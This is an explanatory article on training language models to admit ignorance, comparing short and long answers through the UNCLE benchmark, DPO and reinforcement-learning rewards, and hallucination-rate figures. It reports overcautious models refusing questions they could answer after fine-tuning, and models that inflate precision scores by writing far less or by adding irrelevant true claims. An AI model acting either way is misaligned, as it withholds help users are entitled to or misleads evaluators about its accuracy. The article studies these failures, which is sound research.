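# Does fine-tuning on short factual questions teach language models to say "I don't know" in long answers?

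## What it means for a model to admit ignorance in short and long answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not they have the facts. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but the form this takes depends on the question. If someone asks only for the producer of a little-known film, the model can reply in a few words with either a name or an admission of ignorance. If they ask for a paragraph covering the film's producer, running time and awards, the model may have learned the first two in training but nothing reliable about the awards. It then has to combine the facts it has with an admission about the awards in the same paragraph.

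If a model that learns to admit ignorance in short answers also does so in long ones, or the reverse, researchers call this transfer. The most direct test so far is *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same facts in both formats. In that test, training on short questions transfers only weakly to long answers. Transfer from long answers to short ones is stronger, but how strong depends on the training method.

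### Abstention, hedging and omission

A model abstains when it declines the whole question, for example by replying "I don't know" when asked who produced a film. If it doesn't know the producer, abstaining withholds nothing useful. But if it is asked for a paragraph about the film and knows the producer and running time but not the awards, abstaining withholds the two facts it knows. It could instead hedge, by giving those facts and saying it isn't sure which awards the film won. It could also omit the awards without saying that anything is missing. The paragraph would then contain no false sentence, but a reader may well conclude that the film won nothing.

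Omission is hard to study for the same reason. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, the model scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of questions about code. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that Sol was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. The score doesn't show whether Sol left them out because it was unsure of them or only because it was being brief.

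Developers want to prevent hallucinations, such as when a model invents an award for a film and states it as confidently as the film's running time. But more hedging is not automatically better. In *LoGU*, an earlier study of long answers by much the same team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept a hedge about a specific detail, such as a person's birthday, but reject one about a person's "early life" as too broad to be useful. They also distinguish two kinds of error. A model may suppress its uncertainty and state things without good grounds, or it may misplace its hedges, putting them on facts it would have got right. Training a model simply to hedge more often will reduce suppression, but it can easily make misplaced hedges more common.

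Whether a hedge is misplaced depends on what the model knows, which researchers can't observe directly. They often ask the model for the same fact several times and count it as unknown if the model never answers correctly. The exact rule differs between studies.

The number of decisions grows quickly with length. On a single fact, the model either answers or abstains. In the film paragraph, it can state, hedge or omit each of three facts, which makes 27 combinations. If the awards are the only unknown fact, only one of the 27 states everything the model knows and flags what it doesn't. Real long answers contain many more facts. When Yang and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write biographies without special training, each contained 27.9 incorrect claims on average, and only 38.8% of the claims were correct, which implies roughly 45 checkable claims per biography. A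 model that hedges as it writes has to decide correctly how to handle each claim in a single pass.

### How training changes what a model does with an unknown fact

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to shape how it answers, and three methods matter here.

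In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives each token of an example, given everything before that token. The loss, which is the number that training is designed to reduce, is the average of −log P(token) over the example. Yang and colleagues compute it over the answer only, not the question. If the examples contain sentences like "I am not sure which awards the film won", the model becomes more likely to write such sentences. But SFT uses only good answers, so the model gets no direct signal against writing a bad one, such as a paragraph that hedges about a running time the model could state correctly.

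Preference optimisation supplies that missing half. Developers give the model a preferred answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this from a fixed set of pairs, without a separate model to score the answers. For each pair the loss is:

```
−log σ( β log[πθ(y_w|x) / πref(y_w|x)] − β log[πθ(y_l|x) / πref(y_l|x)] )
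```

- x is the prompt, here the request for a paragraph about the film.
- y_w is the preferred answer (w for "win"), for instance the paragraph that hedges about the awards.
- y_l is the rejected answer (l for "lose"), for instance a paragraph that invents an award.
- πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x. The θ stands for the model's adjustable weights.
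- πref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the same answer. In *LoGU* the reference is the model as SFT left it.
- β is a positive number, which the developers choose, that controls how far the model may drift from the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the hedged paragraph and halves the probability of the one with the invented award. With β at 1, the expression inside σ becomes log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. The logistic function turns that into 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.63. Because more loss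 remains, training with the smaller β moves the model further from the reference.

DPO compares whole answers. The probability of a paragraph is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and the loss doesn't identify which sentence made one paragraph better than the other. If the two also differ in length or tone, the model learns from those differences too. Short answers have fewer of these other differences, because one can be just a name and the other just "I don't know".

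Developers usually combine methods. Yang and colleagues run SFT first and then DPO, because a model they trained with DPO alone did not express uncertainty effectively.

Both of these methods, as *LoGU* uses them, work from text that exists before training starts. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the current version of the model, so the scores apply to the mistakes it makes at that point in training. Developers use this method, among others, to build current models. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of the largest model in an open family, including one for "instruction following with abstention". The team then merged the specialists into one model and finished with a round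 of SFT.

Whether a model benefits from saying "I don't know" depends largely on the scoring rule. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above one half. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. To score a paragraph, developers also have to decide how many points to give a hedge and how many to deduct for an omission. If there is no penalty for omissions, the model can protect its score by writing less.

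### Why transfer matters

Short questions are easy to write and grade. A developer can turn a database entry into a question and keep the entry as the reference answer, and the grader then has only a few words to compare. Long answers take more work at nearly every step. To build the training data for *LoGU*, Yang and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-4o, to split each answer into atomic claims, which each state one piece of information. For every claim, they retrieved passages from outside sources such as Wikipedia, and GPT-4o judged whether the passages supported it.

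Yang and colleagues note that research on how models express uncertainty has mostly dealt with answers of fewer than ten words, while real uses often call for more than a hundred. Those longer answers mix true and false statements. If the habit of admitting ignorance transferred well from short answers to long ones, developers could train on short questions, which take less effort, and improve long answers with almost no extra work. If it doesn't, a model can do very well on every short test of whether it admits ignorance and still make up facts in long answers.

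### How current models differ on short questions

Those short tests show very large differences between leading models. Artificial Analysis runs one of the most prominent, AA-Omniscience, and updated it in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 3,000 questions on 42 topics, across fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

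The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines it, this is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct:

```
incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
```

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. This means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining or answering in part. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

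The rate does not measure how much each model knows. The firm also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. A reader can use any two of these figures to estimate how many of every hundred questions a model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
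|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than either Gemini model, and also more wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the benchmark, but of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers more than half wrongly. That rate is higher than Opus 5.5's, although Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers in total because it gets more questions right. The rate alone therefore doesn't show which model gives more wrong answers.

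The rate also doesn't fall steadily as models improve. It was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 8%. The effort setting seems to matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. A model's tendency to decline when it lacks an answer therefore seems at least partly separate from how much it knows, which is some reason to think training can change it.

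None of these figures measures long answers. Every AA-Omniscience question has a single reference answer, and a model can avoid a wrong one by declining the question. If it declined to write the film paragraph, it would also leave out the producer and the running time. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is good evidence that it seldom gives a wrong answer to a short question when it could decline, but it could still include an invented award in a paragraph, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test for.

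## How to measure whether admissions of ignorance carry over between formats

A clean test of transfer needs three copies of one model. Researchers train the first on short questions, some of which it should answer with "I don't know", the second on long answers that hedge about particular facts, and the third on ordinary questions and answers that express no uncertainty. They then ask every copy about the same facts in both formats. If the first copy hedges on 30% of the facts it doesn't know in long answers, and the third on 5%, then learning to admit ignorance in short answers has raised that rate by 25 percentage points.

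The third copy is there because any further training changes how a model writes. A model trained on thousands of one-line answers may write shorter paragraphs, whether or not any of those answers admitted ignorance. A comparison with the original model alone could not separate this effect from the effect of training on admissions of ignorance.

Topics should match too. If the short questions are general trivia and the long answers are biographies, a test on biographies favours the long-answer copy for reasons unrelated to length. The wording should also match, both in the training data's admissions and in the test's instructions. Small differences in instructions can matter a lot. *PhantomFill* (2026), which deals with structured forms rather than paragraphs, reports a jump in invented answers from 2% to 100% depending on the output format. The amount of data is hard to equalise because a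 biography can contain dozens of claims and a short answer contains one, so ten thousand examples of each would give the long-answer copy far more practice.

No study here meets all of these conditions. In the *UNCLE* training experiments, Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of short and long examples, but on different topics, and compared the results with the original model. Their test questions come much closer to meeting the conditions.

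### How *UNCLE* pairs short and long questions

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as *V for Vendetta*, producer, Joel Silver. Yang and colleagues first chose people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. To include both obscure and famous subjects, they used the number of properties Wikidata lists for a subject as a rough measure of how much information about it exists online.

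For each of these five domains, they kept the most common properties and removed unsuitable ones by hand, such as a film's IMDb ID number. GPT-4o then turned the remaining properties into questions. The long question about *V for Vendetta* asks for a paragraph on the film's running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions ask for the same facts one at a time, and Wikidata supplies the reference answers, such as 132 minutes for the running time.

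Naming the required aspects makes different models' answers comparable. If two models are only asked to introduce *The Godfather*, one may write about the plot and the other about the awards, and their hedges will concern different facts. But the list also makes the task somewhat artificial, because it prompts the model to address each fact, and most people who ask about a film don't supply a checklist.

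The reference answers can also be too narrow. For *V for Vendetta*, the reference answer lists only "video on demand" as the distribution format, although the film also played in cinemas. A grader might well mark a model wrong for mentioning cinemas.

The published figures for the dataset's size are consistent if the 3,932 questions in the preprint's table of statistics are the long ones. The preprint's abstract gives about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones, and the table also lists 1,066 entities. The abstract of the version that Yang and colleagues published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, gives only "more than 1,000 entities". Each entity would have about 3.7 long questions on average, each covering different aspects. At five or six aspects per long question, there would be roughly 20,000 to 24,000 short questions.

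### Deciding what a model knows and grading its answers

To find out which facts a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask it each short question five times at a temperature of 1, which lets its answers vary. They count a fact as known if any of the five answers is right.

Counting a fact as known if the model gets it right at least once in five attempts is generous. A model with a one-in-five chance of naming the right producer each time will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the producer will usually count as known. If the model then says it isn't sure who produced the film, the hedge counts as a mistake, although it seems reasonable. In *LoGU*, Yang and colleagues instead counted a hedge as justified if the model failed the matching short question. With a single attempt, the model would fail 80% of the time for the same producer. The two studies' hedging scores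 therefore aren't directly comparable.

After the knowledge check, the model answers both the short and the long questions. Each prompt includes an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model is unsure of. *UNCLE* gives two temperatures for this step: 0, which makes the answers nearly repeatable, in its description of the main evaluation, and 0.7 in an appendix on the training experiments. GPT-4o compares the answers with the reference and labels each fact correct, incorrect or uncertain.

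Under the grading instructions for long answers, GPT-4o must mark a fact incorrect if the paragraph doesn't mention it, so a model can't improve its score by leaving out facts such as awards. But the scores don't distinguish a paragraph that omits an award from one that invents an award, because both are marked incorrect.

Two people checked GPT-4o's grading on a random sample of 100 and found error rates of 5% for long answers and 3% for short ones. Most of the errors were of two kinds. On questions with several correct answers, GPT-4o accepted partly right answers that also contained something false. It also sometimes accepted a wrong value for a long number because the value fell within a reasonable range. Neither kind directly involves hedges. An error rate of a few percent could matter when two models differ by only a point or two, but would matter much less when training changes a score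 by 30 points.

One way to remove such errors is to use tasks that require no judgment to grade. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces six such tasks, where a program generates each problem and its single correct long answer.

### Five scores from one set of answers

Yang and colleagues calculate five scores from the labels:

```
Factual accuracy (FA)           = correct / (correct + incorrect)
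Uncertain accuracy (UA)         = unknown and hedged / all hedged
Unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR) = unknown and hedged / all unknown
Known-to-correct rate (KCR)     = known and correct / all known
Expression accuracy (EA)        = (known and correct + unknown and hedged) / all facts
```

Factual accuracy covers only the facts that the model states without a hedge. Uncertain accuracy is the share of hedges that fall on facts the model doesn't know. UUR and KCR instead start from what the model knows, and EA combines them.

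Suppose a paragraph should cover ten facts, of which the model knows six:

| | Stated correctly | Stated wrongly | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (6) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown (4) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The model states eight facts and gets five right, so its factual accuracy is 62.5%. One of its two hedges is on an unknown fact, so its uncertain accuracy is 50%. It hedges on one of the four unknown facts, so its UUR is 25%, and it correctly states five of the six known facts, so its KCR is 83.3%. Those five correct statements and one correct hedge cover six of the ten facts, so its EA is 60%.

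EA alone can hide a change in how often a model admits ignorance. If the same model never hedged, and stated all six known facts correctly and all four unknown ones wrongly, its EA would also be 60%, but its UUR would be zero. If it hedged on everything, its UUR would be 100%, but its KCR would be zero and its EA 40%. A study of transfer therefore needs to report both UUR and KCR in both formats.

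A model that hedges at random will, on average, have an uncertain accuracy equal to the share of facts it doesn't know. That share is 40% in this example, so the model's score of 50% is only slightly better than chance, and with two hedges the difference could easily be luck.

EA is an average of KCR and UUR, weighted by the shares of known and unknown facts. That makes it possible to work backwards from published scores:

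```
share of facts known = (EA − UUR) / (KCR − UUR)
```

In the example this gives (60 − 25) / (83.3 − 25), or 60%, as it should. The calculation helps with a problem in before-and-after tests. Once a model has learned to say "I don't know", it may decline all five questions in a new knowledge check, and facts it used to give correctly would then count as unknown. For Llama-3-8B, the scores in *UNCLE* imply a known share of about 61% before training and after each type of training, so Yang and colleagues seem to have kept the original labels. That is the right choice, because relabeling the facts after training could make an overly cautious model look ignorant.

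### What untrained models did

Yang and colleagues first tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 without any extra training. All figures in this table are percentages:

| Model | UUR, long | UUR, short | KCR, long | KCR, short | UA, long | UA, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 87.9 | 97.4 | 32.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 87.2 | 95.1 | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.8 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
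| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8 | 2.9 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 29.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 | 2.4 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 41.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8 | 1.9 | 85.4 | 92.5 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 3.5 | 78.9 | 89.7 | 46.7 | 25.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.9 | 5.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 37.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0 | 4.1 | 79.9 | 85.5 | 57.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.8 | 4.8 | 84.7 | 92.2 | 44.3 | 22.8 |

The highest UUR is GPT-4's 6% in long answers. The models admitted ignorance about almost none of the facts they didn't know, although they were explicitly prompted to. Eight of the ten admitted ignorance slightly more often in short answers than in long ones. All ten stated a larger share of their known facts correctly in short answers.

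Yang and colleagues contradict themselves about which models hedge more accurately. In the introduction, they say that open models do. In their discussion of the results, they say that closed models hedge less often but more accurately. Their scores support the introduction, since every open model has a higher uncertain accuracy than every closed one in both formats.

The open models weren't necessarily better judges of their own knowledge. The scores imply that Llama-3-8B didn't know roughly 38% of the facts and GPT-4 didn't know roughly 15%. If they had hedged at random in long answers, their uncertain accuracies would have been about 38% and 15%, and they scored 41.2% and 13.8%. Llama-3-70B did better than chance, with 40% against an expected 23%. Some closed models' figures are also inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores imply that it knew 75% of the facts in the long test and 87% in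 the short one, although both tests used the same facts. The comparison between open and closed models is too unreliable to support either version of the claim.

These results are also out of date. Current models can be far more likely to decline a short question, as Gemini 4 Argon's results on AA-Omniscience show. The closest thing to a newer paired test is *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025). It tested 16 small open models, including versions of Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, but scored only whether the answers were correct.

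More recent evidence on hedging isn't paired. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that the models it tested hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. These results make it unlikely that the problem has gone away, but they can't show whether this year's leading models behave differently in short and long answers.

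### Scoring answers without a list of required facts

Most studies of long answers score whatever claims the model makes and have no matching short questions. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach with biographies. It splits each biography into atomic facts, checks each one against Wikipedia, and calculates precision, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. The model's score is the average precision over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals.

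Precision measures only the claims an answer contains. If a model knows a film's producer for certain and has a fair idea of five other facts, it can score 100% by naming only the producer. Min and colleagues warn that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer more often.

Later work adds a measure of how much the model says. LongFact is a set of prompts, written by GPT-4, on 38 topics, and its creators score the answers with a method called SAFE, which checks claims through Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same scoring formula but extract only claims that evidence could support or contradict, leaving out things like advice and opinions. If an answer contains T claims, and S of them have support, then:

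```
precision P  = S / T
recall R     = min(S / K, 1)
F1@K         = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0
```

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 14 supported claims out of 20 has precision, recall and F1@K all equal to 0.70. An answer consisting of one supported claim has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.05 and its F1@K is below 0.10.

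Choosing K is difficult because it is usually impossible to list every claim that an ideal long answer should contain, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models make in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader, uses the median number of supported claims, which is never higher. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. That seems safer, because readers can see whether a model became more accurate or merely wrote less.

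A particular risk of training on short questions is that the model's long answers become much shorter, which can look like an improvement if only precision is measured. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One of them, FAITH, uses short questions with short reference answers. When asked for biographies, the FAITH model wrote about one sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the original model. It had the highest precision of all the models, at 0.374 compared with the original's 0.351, but its recall was only 0.019, compared with 0.472.

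Models can also raise precision by adding claims that are true but irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues removed such claims, precision fell for every model that wrote at length, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other factual requests.

Researchers also have to decide how to score refusals. In Min and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and its published score of 58.3% excludes those refusals. The score would be 50% if refusals counted as zero and 64.2% if they counted as fully correct, but counting them as correct would let a model get 100% by refusing everything. Amatya and colleagues found that the papers behind their five methods treat refusals differently. One used a metric that credits them, and another left them out.

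How a study scores answers with no checkable claims can affect its results more than the training does. On a set of general factual requests, most of the FAITH model's answers contained no such claims. Its precision was 0.101 when Amatya and colleagues counted those answers as zero and 0.781 when they left them out. *FactBench* (2024) handles this problem by reporting refusal rates separately, and Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing both the abstention rate and the number of claims.

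Even with those numbers, claim-based scores are a poor measure of hedging. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so it would probably skip a sentence like "I'm not sure which awards the film won" and give the paragraph the same score as one that never mentioned awards. FActScore can penalise an admission. In one biography, the search-based chatbot Perplexity AI wrote that little information existed about the Romanian writer Zamfir Arbore, and this counted as an unsupported fact.

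## Training on short questions and its effect on short answers

To train a model to say "I don't know", developers first have to decide which questions should get that answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) based that decision on the model's own record of right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues use this method, called "Idk", for the short-question training in *UNCLE*.

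### The "Idk" recipe

Cheng and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, and had Llama-2-7B-chat answer each question ten times. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, a check that matches human grading about 90% of the time. If all ten answers were right, they used one as the training example. Otherwise, they used a fixed refusal containing the words "I am not sure what the answer is".

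They ran SFT on half of these examples. They then sampled several answers from the newly trained model for each question in the other half and built preference pairs for DPO:

- If the model knew the answer, the preferred reply was a right answer it had given and the rejected reply was the refusal.
- If it didn't, the preferred reply was the refusal and the rejected reply was a wrong answer it had given.

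Training on these pairs therefore discourages both invented answers and needless refusals. After DPO alone, the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal accurately, so Cheng and colleagues added the SFT loss on the preferred reply, multiplied by a constant.

They tested the result on 11,313 other TriviaQA questions. The figures are percentages of all questions:

| Method | Right answer | Justified refusal | Wrong answer or needless refusal |
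|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 33.1 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 25.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 22.1 |

In the knowledge check, the model answered only 45% of these questions correctly all ten times, so it could have scored 55% by refusing every question. SFT made it far too cautious. It refused 43% of the questions it had always answered correctly, or 19.2% of all questions. DPO restored the correct answers but also reduced justified refusals.

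The effect carried over to other short questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the combined share of correct answers and justified refusals rose from 61.5% with prompting to 69.9% after SFT. Adding DPO lowered it to 66.5%. By the same ten-out-of-ten rule, the model knew the answers to only a quarter of these questions, so its greater willingness to answer after DPO did more harm than it had on TriviaQA.

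The results also depended on which model's knowledge the labels described. When Cheng and colleagues ran SFT on Llama-2 with labels made from Mistral-7B's answers instead of its own, its combined score on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 69.0%. With labels from Baichuan2-7B, the score was 61.9%. Those datasets also contained more refusals, which explains some of the drop. Even so, a model trained on another model's labels partly learns which questions look hard, and those aren't always the ones it can't answer.

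### How Yang and colleagues trained their models

Yang and colleagues trained three versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, one on short questions, one on long answers, and one on a mixture of the two. Each version received 40,000 SFT examples and then 20,000 DPO pairs, with three passes through the data at each stage. For the short version, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and again required all ten to be right. They used the *UNCLE* questions only for testing.

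They didn't retrain all of each model's weights. With a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they froze the original weights and trained small additions to them:

```
W' = W + (α/r) · B · A
```

W is one of the model's weight matrices. B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, r is their inner dimension, and α sets the size of the change. Yang and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 16, which for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

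Yang and colleagues applied these additions only to two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. Earlier research had linked stored facts mainly to the feed-forward layers. By leaving those layers unchanged, they hoped to change how the models express the limits of their knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't guarantee that the two stay separate, because attention also affects which facts a model retrieves.

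### Results on short answers

After fine-tuning, both models answered "I don't know" much more often. The table gives their short-answer scores as percentages, along with scores for the same models without fine-tuning but with ten worked examples in the prompt. UUR covers unknown facts, KCR covers known facts, UA covers hedges, and EA covers all facts.

| Model | UUR | KCR | UA | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
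| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 2.42 | 89.2 | 42.3 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ten examples in prompt | 86.2 | 23.4 | 41.3 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on short questions | 38.6 | 79.5 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.47 | 89.7 | 25.9 | 53.8 |
| Mistral-7B, ten examples in prompt | 58.1 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on short questions | 45.8 | 77.0 | 56.7 | 64.1 |

Llama's scores imply that it had learned about 61 of every 100 facts. Before fine-tuning, it stated 55 of those correctly and answered "I don't know" for one of the other 39. After fine-tuning, the figures were 49 and 15. Fine-tuning therefore removed about six correct answers per 100 facts and added about 14 correct uses of "I don't know". For Mistral, the corresponding numbers are about seven and 18.

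After training, both models marked a larger share of their unknown facts than of their known facts as uncertain. Llama did so for 38.6% of its unknown facts and at most 20.5% of its known facts, since it stated the other 79.5% correctly. For Mistral, the figures are 45.8% and at most 23%. Training therefore taught both models something about which facts they lacked, but they still failed to admit ignorance about more than half of them.

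Training wasn't always much better than prompting. With ten examples in its prompt, Mistral handled 63.6% of facts properly, half a point less than after training. But with the same kind of prompt, Llama hedged on most of what it knew, and its EA fell below that of the untrained model with a plain instruction. Training had the advantage of giving a reasonable balance in both models.

### The training and test labels disagree

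Some of the lost correct answers follow from the way Yang and colleagues define a known fact. In training, a model should refuse unless it is right ten times out of ten. In the test, a fact counts as known if the model is right at least once in five attempts. If p is the chance of a right answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

```
P(training label is "refuse") = 1 − p^10
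P(test label is "known")      = 1 − (1 − p)^5
```

| Chance of a right answer | Training label is "refuse" | Test label is "known" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a model names a film's producer correctly half the time (p = 50%). A training question of the same difficulty would almost certainly be labelled "refuse", while the producer would almost certainly be labelled "known" in the test. A model that had learned the training rule perfectly would hedge and lose marks on the test. "Refuse" is the more likely training label when p is below about 93%, and "known" is the more likely test label when p is above about 13%. Between those two values, the training and the test usually reward opposite behaviour.

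We can't tell how much of the fall in KCR this explains without knowing how many facts lie in that range, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Cheng and colleagues used the same ten-out-of-ten rule in training and testing, and after DPO their model still failed to answer at least 13% of the questions that the rule counted it as knowing.

The mismatch also doesn't explain the low UUR. A model that fails five times in a row very probably wouldn't be right ten times in a row, so the training rule calls for a refusal on nearly every fact that the test counts as unknown. Yet the trained models hedged on fewer than half of these facts. Cheng and colleagues' model refused about 70% of its unknown questions on TriviaQA and 61% on Natural Questions. That work used a different model and different questions, but the drop suggests that the habit of refusing weakens somewhat even between two sets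 of short questions.

A less strict training rule would narrow the gap between the labels. Cheng and colleagues tried thresholds below ten out of ten. With these, the model answered more questions correctly but made fewer justified refusals. They also trained one model on all the thresholds, with the desired confidence level stated in the prompt, so a user could make it more or less cautious without retraining.

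### Repeated DPO can make wrong answers more confident

DPO has no natural stopping point because its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, however large the difference already is. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects factual answers. They trained a Mistral-7B model for ten passes on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ordinary preferences between chatbot answers, and asked it 22,267 short factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for its tokens was at least 95%.

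| | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | – |
| After 1 pass | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| After 8 passes | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| After 10 passes | 2,137 | 42.9% |

One training pass barely changed the number of confident errors. By the eighth pass, the number was 49% above its starting level. It fell somewhat by the tenth, but accuracy was still falling too. *UNCLE*, by Huang and colleagues, gives two inconsistent figures for three passes: 1,890 in one table, and 9.19% of the questions, or about 2,046, in another. Either would be a clear increase.

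This isn't a direct test of the Idk recipe, because the UltraFeedback pairs don't systematically reward admitting ignorance. In the Idk pairs, the preferred reply to an unknown question is a refusal, so repeated training on them could make the model more certain about refusing instead. But other Idk pairs favour an answer over a refusal, and if the model mistakes an unknown question for a known one, the same training could make it more certain of a wrong answer. Token probability also differs from a model's stated confidence, but it matters here because some systems use it to decide when to withhold an answer, and they would let these errors through.

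Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by capping the difference that DPO rewards, with a lower cap when the original model was less certain. After eight passes, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than ordinary DPO, and its accuracy was still 47.6%.

### Rewards for answering and abstaining

In on-policy reinforcement learning, developers don't have to label each question "answer" or "refuse" in advance. They only set rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. If p is the chance that its answer is right, answering earns p·r_right + (1 − p)·r_wrong on average. It pays to answer when that is more than r_abstain, which means:

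```
p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)
```

With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, this formula gives the 50% threshold described earlier. It gives the 93% crossover in the Idk labels if a wrong answer instead loses about 14 points.

The formula gives the best policy for a set of rewards, but a model in training may not reach it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, studied this problem with a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

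```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With the rewards above, a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions has a mean reward of −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The model learns to abstain on this question, even if it would have found the right answer with a few more attempts.

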